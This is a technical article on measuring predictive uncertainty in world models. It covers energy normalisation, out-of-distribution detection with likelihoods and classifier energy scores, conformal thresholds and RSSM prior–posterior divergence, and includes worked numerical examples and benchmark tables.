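# Predictive uncertainty in energy-based and latent-variable world models

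## World models, energies and what an uncertainty estimate must do

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A robot can use one to simulate a movement before making it, and a driving system can use one to compare the outcomes of braking and changing lanes. An early formulation, according to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), was a control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn a task entirely inside simulations that its own network generated. Later work includes the Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning agents, Meta's V-JEPA 2, DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos.

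Many of these models use an encoder to turn a camera image into a latent state, which is a vector or grid of numbers, and then predict the next latent state. Zidan and colleagues write the general form as p(s′, o′, r | s, a), a distribution over the next latent state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current latent state s and an action a. One image rarely shows everything that matters (a photograph of a car does not show its speed), so the encoder often uses the whole history of observations and actions. Some models, such as the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) in PlaNet and Dreamer, output a distribution over the next latent state, while others output a single point. To predict several steps ahead, the model uses its own outputs as inputs, without new observations. The resulting sequence is called an imagined rollout, and errors compound over its steps.

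A planner will act on a bad prediction as readily as on a good one unless something flags it. The system can then abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, act or use the prediction, or it can hand the decision or the controls to a person. Either response needs a number that rises when the prediction deserves less trust. Some world models already compute energies and others output latent distributions, and either could supply this number. It is still unclear how well they would do so in conditions absent from training, where a warning is most useful.

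### From energies to probabilities

An energy is a number that a model gives to a combination of variables, low when they fit together. Snow on the road and slow driving should get a low energy, snow and fast driving a high one. For an input x and a possible outcome y, the usual way to turn energies into probabilities is the Gibbs formula

p(y|x) = exp(−E(x,y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the partition function, adds up exp(−E(x,y′)) over every outcome y′ that could have occurred. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

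With three outcomes, Z(x) is a sum of three terms, but with images the sum is far too long to compute. The number of possible 64 by 64 pixel colour pictures, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has 29,593 digits. Training by maximum likelihood requires only how Z changes as the model's parameters change. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, show that this change equals an average over samples drawn from the model. Drawing those samples takes Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits low-energy points more often than others. Running the walk to convergence takes a lot of computation, and cutting it short biases the result. Other methods avoid Z. Score matching, for instance, fits only the slope of log p as the outcome varies, and Z drops out of that slope because it is the same for all outcomes. Researchers are still working on the problem, and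 *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning the constant as one additional parameter. A world model needs such a constant for each state and action, since Z depends on x.

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture for autonomous machines that has a world model at its centre and leaves the energies unnormalised. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain why in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. A system that drives a car has to choose the right action, and the exact probabilities of the other actions do not matter as long as they are lower, so the energies only need to rank the outcomes correctly. Training lowers the energy of inputs and outcomes that occurred together and keeps the energy of other pairs higher. The system then predicts by searching for the outcome with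 the lowest energy. Dawid and LeCun call uncertainty "challenging to understand" in this setting. They describe energies as uncalibrated and measured in arbitrary units, so the outputs of two separately trained models are not comparable.

The proposal represents multiple possible futures with a latent variable z, an extra, unobserved input. For another car at a junction, z might stand for what its driver is about to do. Each value of z yields one prediction, so varying z yields a set of them. When an outcome y arrives, the model uses the z that explains it best, so that F(x,y) is the minimum of E(x,y,z) over z. It can also pool all values of z in a soft average, which takes more computation in high dimensions. In Dawid and LeCun's example, the model has learned an ellipse and z is the angle, so minimizing over z makes the energy of any point its squared distance to the nearest point on the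 curve. The set of predictions becomes a distribution only if z itself has probabilities. If z can carry enough information, some value of it will reproduce any outcome, and the model collapses, with every energy falling to zero and no longer distinguishing plausible outcomes from implausible ones.

### Three outcomes, three inputs

The table shows the energies a hypothetical model assigns to three possible outcomes for each of three inputs. The last column gives the entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the outcomes. Entropy is zero when the prediction is certain and reaches ln 3, about 1.10 nats, when all three outcomes are equally likely.

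| Input | Energies | Probabilities | Lowest energy | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 0 | 0.08 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 1.10 |
| C | 10, 15, 15 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | 10 | 0.08 |

A and B have the same minimum energy, so a rule that accepts any prediction whose minimum energy is below a threshold accepts both. But the model puts almost all of its probability on one outcome for A and spreads it evenly across the possible outcomes for B, which makes B ambiguous.

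A and C have the same probabilities because adding 10 to every energy multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(−10), which cancels. A rule based on entropy therefore accepts C whenever it accepts A, although none of the three outcomes fits C well. If the absolute level of the energy is meaningful, C is an unfamiliar input, and the model has picked the least bad of three poor fits. Ambiguity and unfamiliarity are separate quantities, and an input with energies (10, 10, 10) would be high in both.

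That condition may not hold. Suppose the first outcome is what happened for both A and C. The likelihood loss is −ln 0.987, about 0.013, in both cases, so lowering C's energies to A's level would not reduce it. The pairwise hinge loss that Dawid and LeCun give as an example of contrastive training has the same property. It requires only that the observed outcome's energy be lower than a wrong one's by some margin, and with a margin of 5 the loss is exactly zero for both inputs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about image classifiers, where adding any constant to all the outputs for an image leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. The paper's method uses that freedom to train the overall level of the outputs as a measure of how probable the image is.

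In ordinary classifiers the level may carry information anyway. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) take a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and show it one picture from CIFAR-10 and one from a set of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. The network's confidence is 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11. This is the pattern of A and C in a real network. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the output for the right class on familiar images and so lowers their energy. That tendency is plausible, but the loss does not determine the level, and whether the gap appears for other inputs has to be tested.

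### Four quantities called energy

The word has at least four uses in this literature, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

So far, "energy" has meant compatibility energy. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the encoding of the next or a hidden observation instead of its pixels. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) defines the energy of such a model as its prediction error in latent space. The model encodes the current observation, the predictor applies the action, and the energy is the distance between the result and the encoding of the observation that follows. Because it is a distance, this energy does have a fixed floor at zero, but its unit still depends on the encoder, since doubling the length of all latent vectors quadruples every squared distance.

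The classifier energy score, the number in the comparison of the two pictures, is the negative log-sum-exp of a classifier's outputs. It is a function of a single input and does not depend on an outcome.

Planning adds a third sense of "energy". Terver and colleagues encode a picture of the goal, use the model to predict the states that each candidate sequence of actions would lead to, and sum the distances between those states and the encoded goal. They call this sum an energy, and the planner looks for the actions that minimize it. The sum measures how desirable a predicted future is and gives no evidence about whether the prediction is right. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, the route through the wall may well have the lowest planning energy.

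Forecasters, finally, use "energy score" for a way of marking a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is in. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification*, write it as

S(F, y) = E‖z − y‖ − ½ E‖z − z′‖,

where E now stands for an average, and z and z′ are independent draws from the forecast F. The first term is the typical miss. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster gains nothing by feigning certainty. Take an outcome that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A forecast that puts half its weight on each scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 whichever way it falls. A forecast of exactly 1 scores 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so 0.5 on average, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 always scores 0.5. Lower is better, and the honest forecast wins. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.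 It judges a forecasting method over many cases. It cannot tell a robot beforehand that the next prediction is poor.

### Chance, ignorance and changed conditions

B's three equal probabilities could have two different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the second. The coin toss is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more training data would not remove, while the Swahili question is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned but could learn from more data. Knowing which kind is present therefore helps in deciding whether to collect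 more data.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a robot with a force sensor in its wrist can predict how a block of unknown weight will move much better than a robot with only a camera.

In practice, most estimates of epistemic uncertainty compare several models. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the predictions of separately trained models. When the predictions are probabilities, a common formula subtracts the average entropy of the members' predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. If two models both predict 50–50 between a left and a right branch, both entropies are 0.69 nats and the disagreement is zero, because the predictions are identical. If one model gives 99%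 to the left branch and the other gives 99% to the right, the averaged prediction is still 50–50, but each model's own entropy is only 0.06 nats, so the disagreement is 0.64 nats.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to reading that number as the uncertainty that more data would remove. With finite data it is only an estimate of the removable part, and they show that it can be far off. This can happen in an ensemble when all members learn the same mistake from the same data and therefore agree. They also consider the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude, because researchers have used each word for several different quantities. They instead define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under current beliefs, so the right measure depends on the loss function. Squared-error loss leads to variance,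 and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. If a robot's loss is 1 for a needless stop and 100 for a collision, it should stop once the probability of a collision passes about 1%. Uncertainty about the pattern on the wallpaper is irrelevant to that decision, but the entropy of the whole latent state includes it.

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data the model was trained on. For a world model, the term covers two situations. In an appearance shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the inputs look different but the rules of the environment stay the same, as when someone repaints the room or dims the lights. In a dynamics shift, a form of concept shift, the same state and action lead to a different outcome, as when a block looks the same but now weighs twice as much.

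### Before and after the outcome

The available signals differ more in which of the two shifts they can detect than in method. A system computes the entropy of a prediction, the disagreement of an ensemble and the classifier energy score from the model's input, so all three are available before it acts. They can respond to a repainted room because the input has changed. With the heavier block, the camera image is the same as before, so the latent state and all three signals are also the same. A better ensemble would not help. Training on blocks of many weights would justify uncertainty about all blocks, but the model still could not tell from an image that this one is heavier.

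The first push reveals the heavier block. The observed prediction error, also called surprise, is the distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next observation. In a joint-embedding model, it is the compatibility energy of Terver and colleagues, evaluated on the real outcome. It cannot be computed early by substituting the model's own prediction for the outcome, because the distance would then be zero by construction. This signal can therefore detect a change in dynamics, but only one step late. That delay is acceptable for a robot that pushes a block but may not be for one that steps off a ledge. The division also becomes less strict over time, since a model with memory includes the failed push in its history, and its later predictions may become less certain.

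### Alarms, calibration and thresholds

Any of these signals is only a score until someone tests how well it separates good predictions from bad ones, or familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. If three good cases score 1, 2 and 4 and three bad ones score 3, 5 and 6, the bad case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to each one doesn't change it, and it doesn't show where to set the threshold.

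The false-alarm rate, which is the share of good cases that trigger the alarm, depends on that threshold. The number of false alarms also depends on how many predictions are made. At ten predictions a second, a rate of 1% means six false alarms a minute. Papers on unfamiliar inputs often report a measure called FPR95, whose name can be confusing. Liu and colleagues count a familiar input as a "positive", so their false positives are unfamiliar inputs that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. FPR95 is therefore the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger no alarm when the false-alarm rate is 5%.

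A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct. For example, 90% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9 are correct. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that a system can use this confidence to decide when to defer to a person, so a less accurate model may be more useful if it is better calibrated. Their model reached 72.2% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary network of the same design, but it was almost perfectly calibrated while the ordinary network was badly overconfident. Calibration alone is not enough, however. A model that reports 70% confidence for every prediction and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which predictions will fail.

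Raw energies and latent distances are not probabilities, so calibration in this sense does not apply to them directly. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set a threshold for them that bounds the error rate on similar data. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, keeps some cases out of training, computes a score for each and sorts the scores. With n held-out cases and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

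Suppose a robot's model produced these prediction errors on nine held-out pushes: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9. For α = 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest error, 1.1. If the tenth push comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds 1.1 only if it lands in ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of two in ten. Before the push, the robot can therefore expect the true latent state to lie within 1.1 of the prediction at least 80% of the time. After the push, an error above 1.1 is a reason to raise an alarm. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the threshold will then be larger. A smaller α requires more data, and for α = 5% the rule gives no finite threshold with fewer than 19 held-out cases.

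The guarantee holds on average over all inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish this marginal coverage from conditional coverage, which must hold for each input separately, and give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case. A robot's predictions could meet a 90% guarantee and still be wrong for every push beside a shelf, if those are no more than a tenth of its pushes and its predictions for pushes in open space are all right. Successive frames from one run are also too similar to count as independent draws, so nine frames from a single push cannot replace nine separate pushes.

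The ranking argument fails as soon as the new case stops resembling the held-out ones. With the heavier block, errors may exceed 1.1 on most pushes instead of one in five, and the excess is a sign that something has changed. But as long as the inputs look the same, a threshold on a score computed before the push, such as ensemble disagreement, keeps flagging pushes at its usual rate while the predictions go wrong.

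## Energy scores and likelihoods on unfamiliar images

Researchers first tried energies and likelihoods as warning signals on still images, where they are easy to test. They train a model on one collection of pictures, show it another, and check whether the scores differ between the two. Christopher Bishop had proposed in 1994 that a network should reject any input that a separate density model assigns a low density, because the network probably saw few examples like it in training. By 2018, deep generative models could compute such densities for colour photographs.

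### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10, the photographs of animals and vehicles from the earlier example. Glow maps an image through invertible steps to a vector that should follow a Gaussian distribution. The image's likelihood can be computed exactly from the Gaussian density at that vector and how much the steps stretch or shrink space. The paper gives likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

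A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN, a collection of house numbers it had never seen. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers. A second Glow, trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), averaged 2.958 on clothing and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Models trained on CelebA's faces or on the large photograph collection ImageNet also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. Researchers now call this the likelihood paradox.

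Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect outside flows, in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a distribution over a latent vector. The RSSM extends the variational autoencoder's training objective to sequences. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the result almost unchanged, and the order of the two collections never reversed during training. However, a Glow trained on house numbers gave house numbers the higher likelihood, so flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would not fix the detector.

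### Simple images and typical sets

The house numbers in SVHN get higher likelihoods partly because they vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the average image and show that a collection with the same mean as the training data but a smaller variance should get a higher likelihood. SVHN fits that description, since its three colour channels have variances, summed over the pixels, of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow that changes volume by the same factor for every image, the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the parameters, which would explain why an ensemble did not help. As this account predicts, moving the pixels of either collection towards middle grey raised its likelihood.

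A Gaussian model can assign higher density to new data than to the data it was trained on. Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in each of 3,072 dimensions and fits the training data perfectly. The average log-density per dimension is a constant minus half the variance of the data, so new data with the same mean and half the variance score 0.25 nats higher per dimension, or 768 nats per image. The point exactly at the mean has the highest possible score, 1,536 nats above the training average, yet the model would almost never generate it. The model's samples lie close to a sphere of radius √3072, about 55, because there is so little volume near the centre.

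*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on that observation. Familiar inputs should lie in the model's typical set, the region that holds most of the probability, which need not contain the points of highest density. The paper's test therefore flags an input or batch if its average log-likelihood is too far above or below the training average. The test detected several of the difficult datasets. It cannot work when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same distribution of likelihoods, which Grathwohl and colleagues point out sometimes happens.

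Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the paradox to simple images getting high likelihoods whatever data the model was trained on. They correct for this by comparing the model's likelihood with an estimate of the image's complexity, such as the size of the compressed file. Suppose a model trained on photographs needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and 2.4 for a house number, while a general-purpose compressor needs 5.0 and 3.0. The model uses 1.5 fewer bits than the compressor on the photograph but only 0.6 fewer on the house number, so the corrected score correctly ranks the photograph as more familiar. Across many datasets, the correction works about as well as other detectors, or better. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic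 Models* (2023) finds that complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models too.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem would remain even if the model had learned the true distribution exactly, whereas the explanations above all leave open the possibility that a better model, or a better test on its likelihoods, would solve it. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the data are represented. For an invertible change of coordinates z = f(x), the new density is the old one divided by |f′(x)|, or by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant in several dimensions.

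If a measurement x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, the value 0.9 has density 1.8 and the value 0.1 has density 0.2, so 0.1 looks like the anomaly. If the instrument records x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and nothing looks anomalous. If it records x⁴, the value that was 0.1 has density 50 and the value that was 0.9 has density 0.62, so the order has reversed even though the information about the object is the same. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points. The typicality test has the same weakness, since every point of a uniform distribution is typical. Fixing the overall distribution in advance does not help either, because in two or more dimensions there is a transformation that leaves a Gaussian unchanged while swapping the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly.

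Le Lan and Dinh accept that nobody picks coordinates in order to mislead a detector, but note that camera settings, image processing and downsampling all transform the data for reasons unrelated to anomalies. Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) instead attribute the paradox to estimation error. They assume that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, so a perfect model would give unfamiliar images zero density and the paradox must come from errors in estimating the model. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the two distributions overlap.

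Later experiments give little support to the idea that better density models will improve detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted Gaussian clusters to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier and found that detection improved each time they made the fit worse. Flow models that fitted CelebA's faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs, and the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, was a very poor detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained flow models are at least as good as fully trained ones at detecting unfamiliar images, and mostly better.

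A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how this can happen. Familiar data follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar data one around 2, both with variance 1. The correct model, centred at 0, reaches an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also assigns low density to familiar values far below 0. Moving the model's centre towards minus infinity makes it describe the data very badly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, the highest any score can reach here. The detector needs the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. The Jacobians cancel in a ratio of two densities, so the ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, which is why Le Lan and Dinh also favour ratios. However, using a ratio requires someone to specify in advance how the anomalies are distributed. The complexity correction does so implicitly, through the compressor.

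Researchers are still trying to repair likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five earlier repairs and notes that all of them reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers computed from the likelihood. According to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), deep generative models still do worse at out-of-distribution detection than detectors built on classifiers.

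### The classifier energy score

Liu and colleagues turned to classifiers in 2020 because of this failure. A classifier with K classes computes K outputs f₁(x), …, f_K(x) and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function,

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T),

where the temperature T is usually 1. This is the Gibbs formula with the energy E(x,y) = −f_y(x) and an added temperature. The partition function is now a sum of K terms that the classifier computes anyway. Physicists call −T times its logarithm the free energy, and this is the score:

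E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T).

An input counts as unfamiliar when its energy E(x) is above a threshold. The older baseline uses the softmax confidence, which is the largest of the K probabilities. At temperature T = 1, the two scores are related by log(confidence) = E(x) + f_max(x), where f_max is the largest output.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives outputs 9, 7 and 6 for one image and 4, 2 and 1 for another. As with inputs A and C earlier, the confidence is 0.84 for both, but the energies differ, at −9.17 and −4.17. Adding the largest output to the energy gives −0.17 for both images, the logarithm of 0.84, so the difference of 5 disappears. If familiar images tend to have low energies and large top outputs, as Liu and colleagues argue, this addition removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. But energy alone doesn't always distinguish ambiguous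 images from clear ones, as with A and B. Three equal outputs of 8.07, which favor no class, also give an energy of −9.17.

In tests on six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 80.4% to 73.6% for one trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network improved much less on AUROC, which averages over all thresholds. Its average AUROC rose from 0.909 to 0.919, but AUROC fell on textures and house numbers.

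An ordinary classification loss does not determine the overall level of the energy, so Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier further to control it. They added a penalty for familiar images with energies above one threshold and for outliers with energies below another, proportional to the square of the distance past the threshold. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of web images, with every picture that also appears in CIFAR removed. The FPR95 fell to 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and 47.6% for CIFAR-100, while accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities for all classes, reached 8.5% and 58.1% with the same data.

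A year earlier, Grathwohl and colleagues introduced the joint energy-based model (JEM), which treats exp(−E(x)) as an unnormalised density of images. Each training step adds the usual classification loss to a second loss that lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of artificial ones. The method generates the artificial images by moving 20 noisy steps towards lower energy. The table compares the resulting scores with others for models trained on CIFAR-10.

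| Model | Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM | Density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM | Slope of log-density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM | Softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier | Softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary classifier | Energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Classifier fine-tuned on outliers | Energy | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

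The figures are AUROCs. The first five rows come from Grathwohl and colleagues and the last two from Liu and colleagues. JEM avoids the paradox, since its density ranks house numbers below photographs more often than not, while Glow's almost never does. But on all three collections, JEM's density detects unfamiliar images less well than its softmax confidence. The slope score, which flags points around which the density changes quickly, recovers most of the difference. JEM is also less accurate than an ordinary network (92.9% against 95.8%), and its training regularly diverged and had to be restarted. It is still used mainly in research, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

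### Later benchmarks

The energy score became standard, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still includes it. However, the score's lead over softmax confidence has largely disappeared. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same rules. It separates "near" image collections, which either resemble the familiar images but show other classes or are hard to detect in experiments, from "far" ones such as textures.

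| Familiar images | Near: softmax | Near: energy | Far: softmax | Far: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.852 | 0.895 |

Energy was ahead on all four far tests and behind on three of the four near ones, mostly by less than a point. No method was best on every test. ASH, which prunes a network's internal activations before computing an energy, did best on the full ImageNet with 0.782 and 0.957, but scored only 0.753 and 0.785 on CIFAR-10.

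Detectors have more trouble when familiar classes change in appearance. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tests with blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes added to the familiar images. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near collections, and the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. They count flagging a blurred dog as an error because the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes. It is less clearly an error when flags are used for abstention, because the classifier's accuracy on this wider set was 54%, down from 76%, so some of the flagged pictures must have been misclassified.

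Li and colleagues give the least favourable recent assessment. Across 14 ImageNet models, scores computed from the outputs, including energy, had an average FPR95 of more than 60%. On pictures of striped textures, these scores did about as well as guessing. They also tended to flag familiar photographs that contain several objects, and separated these from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In practice, an image with several plausible labels seems to lower the largest output as well, although the energy formula does not make this error inevitable, as the example with three equal outputs shows.

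They attribute this to training, which does not push a classifier to learn features it doesn't need to tell its classes apart. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537. An energy computed from the same features cannot recover the difference. Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Even with DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without labels, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate them.

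In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, a drawback that the earlier results did not show. They tested the version that flattens the probabilities, so the energy margins of Liu and colleagues may reduce accuracy less.

### From a list of classes to a latent state

The classifier energy score is cheap because the possible answers form a short, fixed list. A latent world model predicts a vector, so the sum over classes becomes an integral over all latent vectors. If the energy is the squared distance between the predicted latent state ŝ and the next one, as it can be in a joint-embedding model, the integral has an exact value:

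∫ exp(−‖s − ŝ‖²) ds = π^(d/2),

where d is the number of dimensions. The result is the same for every ŝ, and therefore for every state and action, so the score would never change. A model that outputs a normalised distribution over the next latent state has the same problem, because its partition function is always 1. Later versions of Dreamer are a partial exception. The random part of their latent state consists of categorical variables, each with a fixed list of values, so one could compute an energy score for each. As with classifiers, though, the loss would not determine its level.

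A density over latent states is still possible, and a Jenga-playing robot and a score called JEPA-SCORE both use one. Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies more strongly to latent states than to pixels, because the encoder determines the coordinates and a retrained encoder may rank the same observations differently. Training the encoder to produce a Gaussian distribution does not remove this ambiguity. The problem of overlap, as with cats and dogs, also remains. If the encoder maps a new object to the same latent state as a familiar one, no score computed from that state can distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier on top of DINOv2's features detected unfamiliar images better than a fully supervised network in every comparison, which is somewhat encouraging because some world models predict in that feature space.

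Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model assigned its highest likelihood to images of a single uniform colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A robot whose camera is covered receives almost exactly such an image, so an alarm that responds only to low likelihood would not go off.

These benchmarks also test a slightly different ability from the one a world model needs. When a classifier is given an image of an object from none of its classes, every answer it can give is wrong, so detecting the unfamiliar input and detecting the error are the same task. For a world model the two tasks differ, because it can correctly predict that an unfamiliar kind of cup will fall when pushed off a table, and it can mispredict an object that looks familiar, such as the heavier block.

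## Models that predict a distribution over the next latent state

When a model predicts a distribution over the next latent state, the width of that distribution provides an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. The RSSM (2019) is the best-known example. In 2026, several groups adapted joint-embedding models to predict distributions as well.

### How an RSSM predicts and learns

An RSSM's latent state has a deterministic part h and a random part z. At each time step t, the model does the following:

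1. A recurrent network computes h_t from h_{t−1}, z_{t−1} and the last action. The same inputs always give the same h_t, which serves as the model's memory.
2. A second network uses h_t to compute the prior p(z_t | h_t), a forecast of the random part before the next image arrives.
3. When the image o_t arrives, an encoder combines it with h_t to compute the posterior q(z_t | h_t, o_t).
4. The model draws z_t from the posterior, and decoders reconstruct the image and the reward r_t from h_t and z_t.

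In an imagined rollout, the model skips the third step and draws z_t from the prior. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the original RSSM as using Gaussians with a separate variance for each coordinate. Later Dreamers use categorical variables, so entropy replaces variance as the measure of uncertainty.

Training maximizes the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the log-probability of the recorded images and rewards. Each step contributes

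ln p(o_t | h_t, z_t) + ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − KL(q(z_t | h_t, o_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)),

averaged over draws of z_t from the posterior. The first two terms are high when z_t carries enough information to reconstruct the image and the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Reducing it trains the prior to anticipate the posterior. It also removes details from the posterior that the prior cannot anticipate, unless they improve the reconstruction by more than they cost.

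### Prior variance and prior–posterior divergence

The prior's variance is available before the robot acts, and a planner can compute it for every action it considers. It should be large where similar situations in the training data had varied outcomes. The divergence between posterior and prior is available only after the next image arrives, like the observed prediction error. For one Gaussian coordinate with prior mean μ_p, posterior mean μ_q and standard deviations σ_p and σ_q, it equals

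ln(σ_p/σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²)/(2σ_p²) − ½.

Suppose the coordinate encodes the position of a block, and the image always fixes that position to within a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

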